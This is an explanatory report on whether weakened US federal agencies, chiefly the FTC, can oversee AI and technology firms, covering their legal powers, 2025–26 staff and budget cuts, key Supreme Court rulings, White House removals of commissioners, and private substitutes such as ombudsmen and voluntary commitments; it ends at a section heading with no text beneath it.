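# Can weakened US federal agencies oversee AI and technology firms, and can oversight boards, ombudsmen and voluntary commitments take their place?

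## Federal regulators and the private bodies that stand in for them

No single authority in the United States supervises technology companies or the artificial intelligence (AI) they build. Various federal agencies, most of them older than the web, do this work using powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as policing false advertising or licensing broadcasters. Since 2025 these agencies have lost staff, money and some of their independence from the White House, while the companies have grown. The companies are also overseen by ombudsmen, review boards and outside assessors that they largely appoint or pay for themselves, and they make public promises of good conduct.

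Politicians disagree about how far to rely on these private arrangements. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies in September 2026, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The same day, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, called for strong federal standards and independent testing.

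### How a federal regulator works

Technology firms deal with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more often than with any other agency. It handles consumer protection and competition in most of the economy. Lawyers call it an independent agency because Congress put a commission in charge and gave its members some protection from being dismissed by the president. President Trump has challenged that protection since 2025 by dismissing commissioners. Like other regulators, the FTC works in four steps.

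A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. For the FTC, the starting point is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and unfair methods of competition. According to an FTC (2025) memo on the agency's authority, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test is limited to a particular technology, so both apply to chatbots as well as mail-order catalogues. However, the FTC's general investigative power does not cover banks or common carriers such as telephone companies. The Act also defines a corporation as a body that seeks profit for itself or its members, so a true charity falls largely outside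 it.

The FTC then gathers information, in consumer cases mainly through the civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents, testify or answer written questions. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court is contempt. Under Section 6(b), the FTC can also require reports from a whole group of companies, even if it suspects none of them of an offence, and publish parts of what it learns. Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing the deal. If the government asks for more information, they cannot lawfully close until they supply it.

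Next the agency either writes a rule for everyone or brings a case against someone. Rules on unfair or deceptive practices are laborious. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and must offer hearings at which interested parties get a limited right of cross-examination. Other statutes, on narrower subjects, allow a simpler procedure. To bring a case the commission needs only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The company can fight before an administrative law judge inside the agency, with appeals to the commission and then to a federal court. Or it can settle by signing a consent order, a set of binding terms that it accepts without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comments for 30 days before making such an order final. (Where a court enforces the terms, the settlement is a consent decree.)

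Finally, the FTC's remedies are weaker than its reputation suggests. Civil penalties apply mainly to breaches of an existing rule or order, and a federal court has to impose them. A company that deceives its customers for the first time, in breach of Section 5, can therefore usually expect an order to stop, and risks a fine only if it does so again. Refunds have also become harder to win. For decades the FTC won most of its refunds by suing under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, until the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the section does not authorise them. To get refunds in an ordinary Section 5 case, the agency must now finish the administrative case and any appeals, then sue again and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to the Senate commerce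 committee in April, repeats the agency's request that Congress restore the old power.

### Which agency covers what

Other agencies follow the same four steps under different statutes, and their power to compel companies varies a good deal.

| Agency | What it covers for AI and technology firms | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deception, unfair practices, children's privacy, competition | Documents, testimony and reports; orders to stop; penalties through a court |
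| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Broadcasters, telephone and other communications carriers, robocalls | Compliance with licence terms; it must also approve any transfer of a broadcast licence |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | What listed companies tell investors, including about AI; brokers and advisers | Regular disclosure; evidence by subpoena; penalties through a court |
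| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Loans, payments and automated credit decisions | Documents and testimony; compliance with its rules; refunds and penalties |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Cars, including driver-assistance and self-driving software | Crash reports; recalls |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including diagnostic software | Evidence of safety before sale, for many devices; inspections |
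| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Discrimination in hiring and at work, including by software | Evidence by subpoena; for a remedy against an unwilling private employer it has to sue |
| Justice Department | Crimes, competition, lawsuits on the government's behalf | Evidence; criminal and civil penalties through a court |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Testing of advanced AI models | Nothing; it tests by agreement with developers |

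Most of these agencies act after harm has occurred. The FDA can keep diagnostic software off the market until its maker produces evidence, but carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when something goes wrong. Companies do not have to show the FTC a chatbot before selling it. The FCC does not generally oversee media companies' conduct, but a company that wants to buy a television network needs the FCC's consent to take over the stations' licences, so the buyer has a strong reason to offer promises.

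CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the only body on the list that Congress did not create. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### No statute for advanced AI models

Congress has not yet put any agency in charge of advanced AI models themselves. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Congressional Research Service counted hundreds of bills since 2017 that used the term "artificial intelligence". Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and none of those established broad authority over the development or use of AI. The law firm Brooks Pierce still found no comprehensive federal AI law in *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

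The nearest thing is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It covers sexual images, including AI-generated ones, published without the subject's consent. Since May 19, 2026, online platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. The FTC enforces that duty, and the Justice Department has separate powers under the law. But the duty applies to the platform that carries the image and sets no standard for the model that made it.

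Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of "frontier models", the industry's term for the most capable systems, to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Officials would license outside verifiers, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it support among some Democrats and safety advocates. Many other AI bills were also waiting for a vote. Saxena, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Londono, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible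 Approach* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that members of the Congress elected in November want more regulation, but that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto.

Presidents have partly filled the gap with executive orders, which their successors can cancel. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, an emergency-supply law, to make companies report on the training and testing of certain powerful models. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any power to require licences or permits for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*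 (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

Yet on June 12, ten days after the administration signed that order, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic shut both off for all customers to be sure of complying, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy site, thought the most likely basis was a 2018 statute on export controls. The legal scholar Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), called the authority plausible and the facts unclear.

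So when Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", he had a recent example. But an export-control order is an unusual form of regulation. It can halt a product overnight on national security grounds, but it doesn't give the public a safety standard or customers a place to complain.

### The substitutes

An ombudsman is someone an organisation appoints to receive complaints about it and report on them. The office comes from Sweden, where parliament chose an official to hear grievances against the state. Newspapers and companies borrowed the title, but they usually appoint their ombudsmen themselves. Few ombudsmen can order a remedy. An oversight board is a standing panel that a company normally creates and funds to review some of its decisions. The best known is Meta's, which rules on which posts stay up on Facebook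 and Instagram.

An assessor, or monitor, is an outside party who checks whether a company is keeping to a legal settlement. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires, such as an AI developer's pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. Self-regulation strictly means rules that an industry or company writes and applies to itself. People often use the term for all of these arrangements, but it doesn't cover an assessor working under a government order.

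How firmly an oversight arrangement binds a company depends on why it exists. A company can usually shrink, ignore or close a board it set up voluntarily, but it cannot drop an assessor required by a consent order when the reports become awkward, because breaching the order brings penalties. Merger conditions, the promises a company makes to win approval of a deal, fall in between. They are formally binding, often for a fixed period, but their effect depends on how far the agency chooses to enforce them. The CBS News ombudsman began as a promise of this kind, which Skydance made while the FCC was deciding whether to approve its purchase of the network's parent company.

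A voluntary commitment can acquire some legal force if a company advertises it, because the FTC may be able to treat the advertisement as deceptive if the company then breaks the commitment. This gives cautious companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely, since it is harder to show that a vague promise misled anyone.

### Six questions to ask of any overseer

Six questions are a better guide to what an overseer can do than its title is, and they apply to a federal agency as well as to a company's own board.

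1. Who appoints the overseer, and who can dismiss it? The president nominates FTC commissioners and the Senate confirms them. A company ombudsman generally owes the job to the company.
2. Who pays? Congress votes the FTC's budget, and can cut it. A private overseer's money tends to come from the firm under review, directly or through a trust.
3. What can it see? The FTC can demand internal documents and sworn testimony. An ombudsman sees what the company agrees to show.
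4. What can it compel? An agency may have orders and lawsuits at its disposal, or, like CAISI, nothing at all. Some private boards can bind their company on a narrow class of decisions and only advise on the rest.
5. What may it publish? The FTC keeps most investigations confidential until it brings a case, so here a private body with a free hand can do better than a regulator.
6. What follows if the company ignores it? Breaking an FTC order exposes a company to penalties for each violation. Ignoring an ombudsman may cost it a bad week in the press.

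### One complaint, two routes

Suppose a woman in Ohio pays for a chatbot whose maker advertises that deleted conversations are permanently erased. She deletes a conversation about her divorce, and a month later the chatbot mentions it.

She reports this to the FTC, and her complaint goes into Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC and other federal, state and local law enforcement agencies search for patterns. It may go no further, because the FTC does not settle individual disputes and one report among millions rarely leads to an investigation. If several hundred people describe the same thing, staff may send the company a civil investigative demand. The company can contest the demand, which takes time, and she will probably hear nothing because the inquiry is confidential.

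Suppose the documents show that the company kept the conversations all along. Its claim about deletion then looks deceptive, and the commissioners can vote to bring a case or decide that they have more urgent ones. If they proceed, the case will probably end in a consent order, in which the company admits nothing, deletes the data and agrees not to mislead customers about deletion again. Breaching that order could be expensive. The woman may get no money, because the *AMG* ruling closed the direct route to refunds. But every other customer is better protected, and the company cannot withdraw from the order.

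If she writes to the company's ombudsman instead, a person reads her message, perhaps within days. The ombudsman can take up a complaint even if no law was broken, such as one about a chatbot that was cruel to her about the divorce. The ombudsman asks the engineers what happened to the deleted text. They have to answer if the ombudsman's charter is strong, but a weak charter lets them end the inquiry by calling the storage system a trade secret. An ombudsman who gets the records and concludes that the advertisement is false can recommend that the company correct it and delete the data. If the company agrees, she has her remedy long before the FTC would have finished reviewing the file. If it refuses, whether anyone outside finds out depends on whether the ombudsman may publish without permission, and on whether the company renews the contract of an ombudsman who does.

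## Staff, budgets and expertise at the federal agencies

The FTC can act on the Ohio customer's complaint only if its staff have time to read it, investigate the company and sue. About 250 employees left the agency in fiscal 2025, nearly a fifth of its staff, and Congress then cut its budget by a tenth for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Other agencies that oversee technology firms also lost staff, though not all of them lost funding.

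Federal budgets count staff in full-time equivalents, or posts. One post is a year's work by one full-time employee or two half-time employees. Because the count is a yearly average, it falls more slowly than the number of employees when many leave late in the year.

### The FTC's staff and money

The table below compares the FTC's record of its past staffing with its requests to Congress, the sums Congress enacted, and two headcounts from early 2025.

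| Fiscal year or date | Money ($ million) | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 310 | 1,101 | Actual |
| 2022 | 376.5 | 1,119 | Actual |
| 2023 | 430 | 1,217 | Actual |
| 2024 | 425.7 | 1,292 | Actual |
| January 2025 | – | about 1,300 | Headcount |
| May 2025 | – | 1,221 | Headcount |
| 2025 | 425.7 | 1,225 | Actual |
| 2026, request | 383.6 | 1,100 | Proposed |
| 2026, appropriation | 383.6 | no figure yet | Enacted |
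| 2027, request | 426.7 | 1,183 | Proposed |
| 2027, House committee bill | 384 | none set | Proposed |

The FTC's finances were already tight when President Trump returned to office. Congress had raised its budget by nearly 40% between 2020 and 2023, and the agency hired about 175 more people, according to the acting inspector general's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (Gould, 2026). But in fiscal 2024, when the FTC had its largest staff since 1983, Congress cut its budget by 1% and provided no extra money to cover a 5.2% pay rise for federal employees.

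In May 2025 FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told a House panel that 94 people had left the agency since January and 1,221 remained, according to Godoy of Reuters. He wanted to reduce that to about 1,100. In the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, sent to Congress on May 30, he requested that number of posts and $42.1 million less than the year before. In February 2026 Congress enacted the sum he had requested.

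The FTC offered staff incentives to leave, and 250 people left in fiscal 2025, nearly double the usual number. More than 100 people took deferred resignation, a government-wide offer of paid leave to employees who agreed to quit by a set date. *At what cost* (Weingarten, 2026), published in the newsletter FTCWatch, reported that the FTC spent $7.6 million on their salaries while they were on leave. The agency estimated that 19 new posts would cost $4 million. At that rate, $7.6 million would have paid about 36 people to work for a year, although the FTC will continue to save the salaries of those who left.

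The FTC hired few replacements, taking on three attorneys between the change of administration and the end of September 2025. Subtracting the departures from a January workforce of about 1,300, and allowing for people who had left before January, leaves roughly 1,100 staff by October 2025. Ferguson therefore probably reached his target within months, but the October total is an estimate, and the FTC has not yet added a 2026 figure to its staffing record.

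In April 2026 Ferguson asked to restore many of the posts. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes the request for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts as an increase of $1 million. The request is $43 million more than Congress enacted for 2026, but officials printed the 2025 budget in the 2026 column and measured the increase against that.

The House Appropriations Committee did not agree to it. Its bill would hold the FTC at $384 million, according to the committee Democrats' summary, *Financial Services and General Government*. The committee approved the bill 34 to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act*, 2026). A committee vote is only an early step. For 2026, the House proposed $389 million for the FTC, but Congress settled on less.

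Taxpayers cover only part of these sums. Companies planning large mergers pay filing fees, which the FTC shares with the Justice Department, and telemarketers pay to use the Do Not Call registry. The FTC expected fees to cover 71% of its 2027 budget request. But Congress fixes the agency's total budget, so when fees rise, the Treasury contributes less and the FTC has no more to spend. Fines don't add to its budget either. Amazon agreed in 2025 to a $1 billion civil penalty, more than twice the FTC's annual budget, and all of it goes to the Treasury.

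### Fewer posts, more duties

The FTC's 2026 request set out where it planned to cut. The figures below are planned posts, not actual departures.

| Activity | 2025 budget | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Merger enforcement | 224 | 201 |
| Other competition enforcement | 172 | 155 |
| Privacy and identity protection | 71 | 63 |
| Marketing practices | 75 | 70 |
| Financial practices | 74 | 70 |
| Advertising practices | 69 | 66 |
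| Enforcement, including checks on existing orders | 59 | 55 |
| Consumer and business education | 20 | 16 |

Including support staff, competition work would lose 51 posts in total and consumer protection would lose 32. Privacy, the consumer protection work most closely related to technology firms' business, would lose 11% of its posts. The 2027 request would restore every line to its 2025 level.

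In 2026 the law firm Steptoe gave a partial account of who had left the FTC. Discussing losses among competition lawyers and economists, it cited an estimate of around 60 departures from the agency. Acting heads were running three of the FTC's four merger units.

The FTC had few technologists to begin with. Popular Science's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* reported in 2023 that the agency planned to hire about 12 people for a new Office of Technology, including security engineers, data scientists and AI experts, which would roughly double its technical staff. That implies about two dozen technologists for an agency that covers most of the economy. They help lawyers understand how a product works. In the Ohio case, an engineer might have to establish whether the company's "delete" button erased a conversation or only hid it.

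In early 2025 the FTC dismissed about a dozen employees from several offices, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025). Ferguson later described those laid off as a handful of probationary employees, who are generally in their first year or two in a post. A young office is particularly exposed to such cuts because so many of its staff are new. The Office of Technology still exists, but neither budget request lists its posts separately, so its present size is unclear.

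The FTC also lost people who run and protect its computer systems, which hold companies' confidential records. Gould lists five senior technology and security roles that were held by three people, all of whom left in 2025.

The Take It Down Act gave the FTC the new duty of making sure platforms remove intimate images on time. The agency had to build a secure system for victims' reports, store graphic evidence safely and find staff trained to deal with people in distress. It asked for $10 million for the first year, made up of $6 million for the systems and $4 million for 19 posts.

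Congress required the FTC to spend at least $10 million of its reduced budget on the new law. That left at most $373.6 million for everything else, 12% less than in 2025. The 19 new posts were also part of the proposed total of 1,100, which would have left 1,081 for existing work. In April 2026, about five weeks before the removal duty took effect, the FTC told senators that it was still looking for people with the right skills. The 1,183 posts in the 2027 request would only match the number in the budget before the law passed.

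### The other regulators

The Trump administration set out to shrink almost the whole federal workforce, in a campaign led at first by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Combined staff at 22 departments and large agencies fell by 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Of those who left, about 83% retired or resigned, and about 2% were formally laid off.

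**SEC.** The Securities and Exchange Commission fared worse than that average. About 18% of its employees left in fiscal 2025 (GAO, *Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026). About 600 took buyouts and more than 270 left by other routes (Gillison, *Under Trump, Wall Street regulator’s headcount falls 18%, watchdog says*, Reuters, 2026). The enforcement division also shrank by 18% (Securities Docket, *GAO Report Finds 18% Decrease in SEC Enforcement Division Staff*). The division that oversees investment funds lost 24% of its staff and told the GAO that it had lost expertise on rulemaking (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Division Overseeing Private Credit Firms Lost 24% of Staff*, 2026). For 2027, the House committee proposed about $2 billion for the SEC, $123 million less than in 2026 but $118 million more than the administration wanted.

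**EEOC.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's staff fell almost 10% in fiscal 2025, from 2,246 to 2,027, while its budget stayed at $455 million, according to the agency's own record.

This gap between funding and staffing was common in 2025, so an agency's appropriation is a poor guide to how many people it has. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group, reports in *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* that the administration had cut the federal workforce by nearly 10% by November 2025. The president's 2026 budget had proposed a cut of about 6%.

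**FCC.** The Federal Communications Commission's 2026 budget is $416.1 million, according to a budget office record in OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses*, up from $390 million in 2025. The House had proposed no increase for 2026, and its committee's bill for 2027 would cut the budget back to $390 million.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is part of the Transportation Department, whose staff fell by 7.6%, from 57,462 to 53,107. The GAO counted whole departments, and most Transportation employees work in aviation, so this figure doesn't show what happened to the small group of NHTSA engineers who examine automated vehicles.

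The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) lost around 20 technologists in early 2025, according to Feiner's *The technology team at financial regulator CFPB has been gutted*. They had helped oversee banks and technology firms moving into finance. A loss of that size would have removed most of the technical staff the FTC planned in 2023.

The Justice Department had almost 2,700 fewer attorneys in March 2026 than at the end of 2024, a drop of 21%, according to Steptoe. Its Antitrust Division, which shares merger review with the FTC, lost at least 86 lawyers and economists by one estimate. Acting chiefs were running 10 of the division's 11 sections.

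### Rehiring in 2026

The FTC began advertising for attorneys, paralegals and statisticians in September 2025. By late February 2026 it had brought in one attorney and was bringing in 15 more, along with 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. Gould says the FTC is emphasizing paralegals to support lawsuits at lower cost. Those 33 people would replace about one in eight of the employees who left in fiscal 2025. Later in the year the FTC and the Justice Department were recruiting attorneys for their merger units.

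Hiring picked up elsewhere too. The news site NOTUS found that the government listed more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, up from about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told NOTUS that he no longer heard of any goal to reduce staff. Recruiters especially wanted technology staff and attorneys, according to Bloomberg Government's *A Year After DOGE, Trump Administration Is Quietly Hiring Again* (2026).

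Advertised jobs may go unfilled, though, and newly hired attorneys will not know cases that began five years earlier. The public administration scholar Kettl (2026) argued in November, in *The number of federal employees is down*, that the government had lost experts faster than employees in general. If that is also true of the regulators, they could take years to recover their abilities even after staffing returns to previous levels.

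### How the FTC compares with the companies

Fortune reported in November 2026, based on Anthropic's securities filing, that the company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of that year. That is about $185 million a day, so the FTC's appropriation for fiscal 2026 equals about two days of Anthropic's revenue.

The comparison gives a fair idea of how easily a large company could outspend the FTC in a dispute, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the FTC can do its job. Revenue is not spare cash, and Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter. A regulator also doesn't need to match a company's spending on computing to find out whether an advertisement was false, and the FTC can demand documents from a company however rich it is. However, the ratio understates the FTC's disadvantage in one respect. The agency has to spread its money over telephone scams, hospital mergers,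 funeral homes and everything else in its remit, so only a small part is available for any one AI company.

Godoy reported that expert witnesses can cost the FTC as much as $30 million in one trial. That is nearly 8% of its annual budget, and about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. The agency cannot afford many such trials at once, so a company that refuses to settle leaves it less money for other investigations. Under Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, the FTC told Congress that defendants' lawyers and experts could outnumber its own by ten to one, according to *Federal Understaffing Spotlight* (2025) from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government.

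### The argument over 1,100 people

Ferguson told the House panel in May 2025 that he had "no doubt" 1,100 employees could accomplish the FTC's mission, because the staff were very good and the agency had shifted its priorities, especially away from writing rules. He also argued that Khan had hired more people than the FTC could pay for. PYMNTS, a financial news site, quoted him as wanting to reach a level "we can actually afford". The agency had cut its spending on contracts by more than $6 million that year, and hoped to save more on data storage and expert witnesses.

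The record supports part of this. The FTC had 1,101 full-time equivalents in 2019 and about as many or slightly more throughout the 2010s, so Ferguson was proposing to return the agency to roughly its size in that decade. Gould confirms that pay was rising faster than the budget before he took over. Steptoe, which advises companies on competition law, warns clients not to assume that the departures have left antitrust enforcers unable to act. It points out that many of the lawyers have gone to work for state attorneys general, some of whom have doubled or tripled their antitrust resources in three years.

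Critics reply that the FTC was already too small at its familiar size. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2021) told Congress that the FTC's capacity had fallen by 37% since 1979 while the economy had grown nearly threefold. The FTC had 1,746 full-time equivalents in 1979, so a staff of 1,100 would again be 37% below that. Under Khan, the FTC asked for more staff to investigate digital platforms and children's privacy, to monitor compliance with its orders, and to anticipate problems with new technology instead of reacting to them.

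Headcount alone cannot settle the matter, because computers have made some legal work faster since 1979 and companies now produce far more evidence. Ferguson's point about rulemaking is more open to challenge. Since the *AMG* decision, the FTC has been able to sue in federal court for refunds much more easily when a company has broken a specific rule than when it has only broken the general ban on deception. Writing a rule therefore makes later cases cheaper. For example, the FTC completed a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies in 2024 and had used it in 11 cases by early 2026. An agency that stops writing rules saves staff time now but may need more of it for later cases.

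Ferguson's request for 1,183 posts also weakens his case. He told Congress in 2025 that $383.6 million would allow the FTC to continue to meet the challenges of its mission, and a year later he said almost the same about $426.7 million. The 2027 request also describes work on children's safety and what it calls censorship by technology companies as expensive and time-consuming. The FTC can probably function with 1,100 people, as it did in 2019, but probably can't also take on the new duties and large lawsuits that Congress and Ferguson want.

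### What gives way first

The FTC's published results are a weak test of the cuts so far, because fiscal 2025 included almost four months under Khan and many departing employees stayed until well into 2025. The agency filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal district court in fiscal 2025, compared with 43 the year before, and obtained 49 permanent injunctions and orders, down from 71. The amount defendants had to pay rose sharply, mainly because of the Amazon settlement. The clearest drop was in education, where new and revised publications fell from 206 to 56.

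Deadlines are a better predictor of which work will suffer from staff shortages. When two companies notify the FTC of a merger, the agency has a limited time to act before the deal can go ahead, so staff must deal with mergers first. The FTC has no deadline for opening an investigation into how a dominant company treats its rivals, and such an investigation may take years and lead to nothing. Steptoe expects that a reduced staff, busy with mergers, may have little capacity left for these cases. It also suggests that shortages may have made officials more willing to settle cases rather than go to trial, although a change of philosophy could also explain this.

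Technical analysis is vulnerable because only a few people do it and the FTC needs them in many cases at once. If one of two engineers who understand advertising auctions leaves, every case about those auctions slows down. The volume of evidence makes this worse. The FTC told Congress in 2025 that its data was growing by 15% a year and that its own servers could not meet the needs of current investigations. It asked for $3.2 million to move more work to the cloud, and has since received a $14.6 million grant from a federal technology fund to build a data analysis system. Better tools and the seven statisticians may make up for some of the losses, but lawyers still need someone who knows what to request from a company's engineers.

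Checking whether companies obey old orders is even easier to postpone. An order binds a company long after the lawyers who negotiated it have left the FTC, and a missed check causes no immediate complaint. The agency reviewed compliance in more than 380 consumer protection matters, covering nearly 2,000 defendants, in fiscal 2024, and in just over 360, covering about 1,700, in fiscal 2025. The fall was modest, and most of the staff departures came too late in the year to affect it much. The FTC has few compliance posts left to cut on the competition side, where it budgets nine for merger orders and one for orders in all other cases.

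## Legal powers and independence from the White House

Congress could fund the FTC's missing staff in its next budget, but money would not restore the legal powers that Supreme Court rulings have taken from federal regulators since 2021. Congress could restore some of those powers by statute, but not the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal by the president, because the Court ruled that protection unconstitutional in June 2026.

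### Refunds, penalties and deference

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court closed the FTC's direct route to refunds. The FTC had sued the payday lender Scott Tucker under Section 13(b), which lets it seek a "permanent injunction" against anyone who is breaking the law or about to. Lower courts had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2021), but the Supreme Court held that such an injunction doesn't include repayment. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that an injunction deals with present and future conduct, and that Congress had written a separate, slower procedure for compensating people afterwards, which starts with an in-house cease-and-desist order.

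The FTC told senators in April 2026 that Section 13(b) had supplied the overwhelming majority of refunds in its fraud cases for forty years. Senator Cantwell said at the same hearing that the agency had returned more than $11 billion to consumers between 2016 and 2020 but only $2 billion since the ruling, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) for the news site Tech Policy Press. Ferguson said it had returned more than $3.2 billion in the past year. His figure for one year is larger than Cantwell's for the whole period since the ruling, so either they were counting different things or one of them was wrong.

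The FTC can still win large sums under more specific laws, such as the statute on online subscriptions behind Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement in 2025, but it often can't when it has only Section 5 to rely on. Mark Meador, the other remaining commissioner, gave senators the example of Aylo, which owns Pornhub. The FTC and Utah had accused Aylo of misconduct involving the distribution of child sexual abuse material. They obtained a strong order against future violations but no compensation for the victims, which Meador thought would have amounted to millions of dollars. Cantwell supports the agency's request to restore its old power.

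Civil penalties, which punish a company and don't compensate its customers, raised a separate constitutional problem. The SEC used to be able to seek fines for fraud either in federal court or before one of its own administrative law judges. It brought its case against George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm before one of its own judges, and fined them $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitles defendants to a jury when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. An agency cannot provide a jury, so the SEC has to seek these fines in federal court.

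The ruling changed little for the SEC, which had already been taking virtually all its contested cases to federal court since 2018, the law firm Patterson Belknap pointed out in *Supreme Court Decision in SEC v. Jarkesy Limits the SEC’s Ability*. The FTC also has to ask a court for civil penalties. Agencies that impose fines themselves are more exposed, and each can expect challenges over whether its penalties need a jury. Judges will ask whether the claim resembles one that courts heard before the agency existed, and whether the payment is meant to punish or to remedy the harm. The law firm Proskauer noted in *Supreme Court Bars SEC Administrative Proceedings for Civil Penalties* that the ruling might not cover orders to stop a practice or hand over profits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that it cast doubt on more than 200 statutes, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *SEC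 In-House Proceedings*. Courts may still uphold many of them.

The day after *Jarkesy*, the Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years, this doctrine had given agencies an advantage in lawsuits by requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if another reading was better. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

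*Loper Bright* matters most when an agency writes a rule that applies an old law to a new technology. It has much less effect on an ordinary fraud case, in which the parties argue about facts. An agency that wants to read its own powers narrowly gets no deference either. At the April hearing Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, cited the decision as a reason for Congress to define the FTC's authority more tightly. Ferguson did not ask for wider powers over AI. He said the FTC should not become a general AI regulator, and described Section 5 as a poor fit for modern data privacy.

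The three decisions leave agencies more dependent on federal judges and, for some penalties, on juries, which makes the loss of experienced litigators more damaging. Cantwell warned that if the FTC stopped bringing Section 5 cases before its own administrative law judge, it would no longer get cease-and-desist orders and would lose even the slow route to refunds.

### The White House takes control

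Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. A president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

On February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It required independent agencies, which had been exempt, to send their important draft rules to a White House budget office for review, as ordinary departments had done for decades. It also told the agencies' heads to consult the White House on their priorities and to treat the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law as binding. The budget director was to check how the agencies spent their money and could, within the law, stop them spending it on particular activities. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of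 banks.

Agencies take years to write rules, and few technology firms are waiting for one. The instructions on legal interpretation and spending have a broader effect because they can affect investigations already under way.

A month later, on March 18, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Trump had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. The White House told the two commissioners that their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, and it alleged no misconduct. The commission had been evenly split since Lina Khan's resignation, and Trump's nominee to replace her was awaiting Senate confirmation. The president was therefore already on course for a Republican majority, and the dismissals mainly removed the dissenters.

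Slaughter sued and won in the district court, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended it, which kept Slaughter out of office while the case continued. According to Good Morning America (2025), Justice Elena Kagan objected that the majority was letting Trump ignore a precedent it had not yet overruled. Bedoya formally resigned and took another job. After one of the Republicans left to become a federal prosecutor, only Ferguson and Meador remained.

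### Senators question the two commissioners

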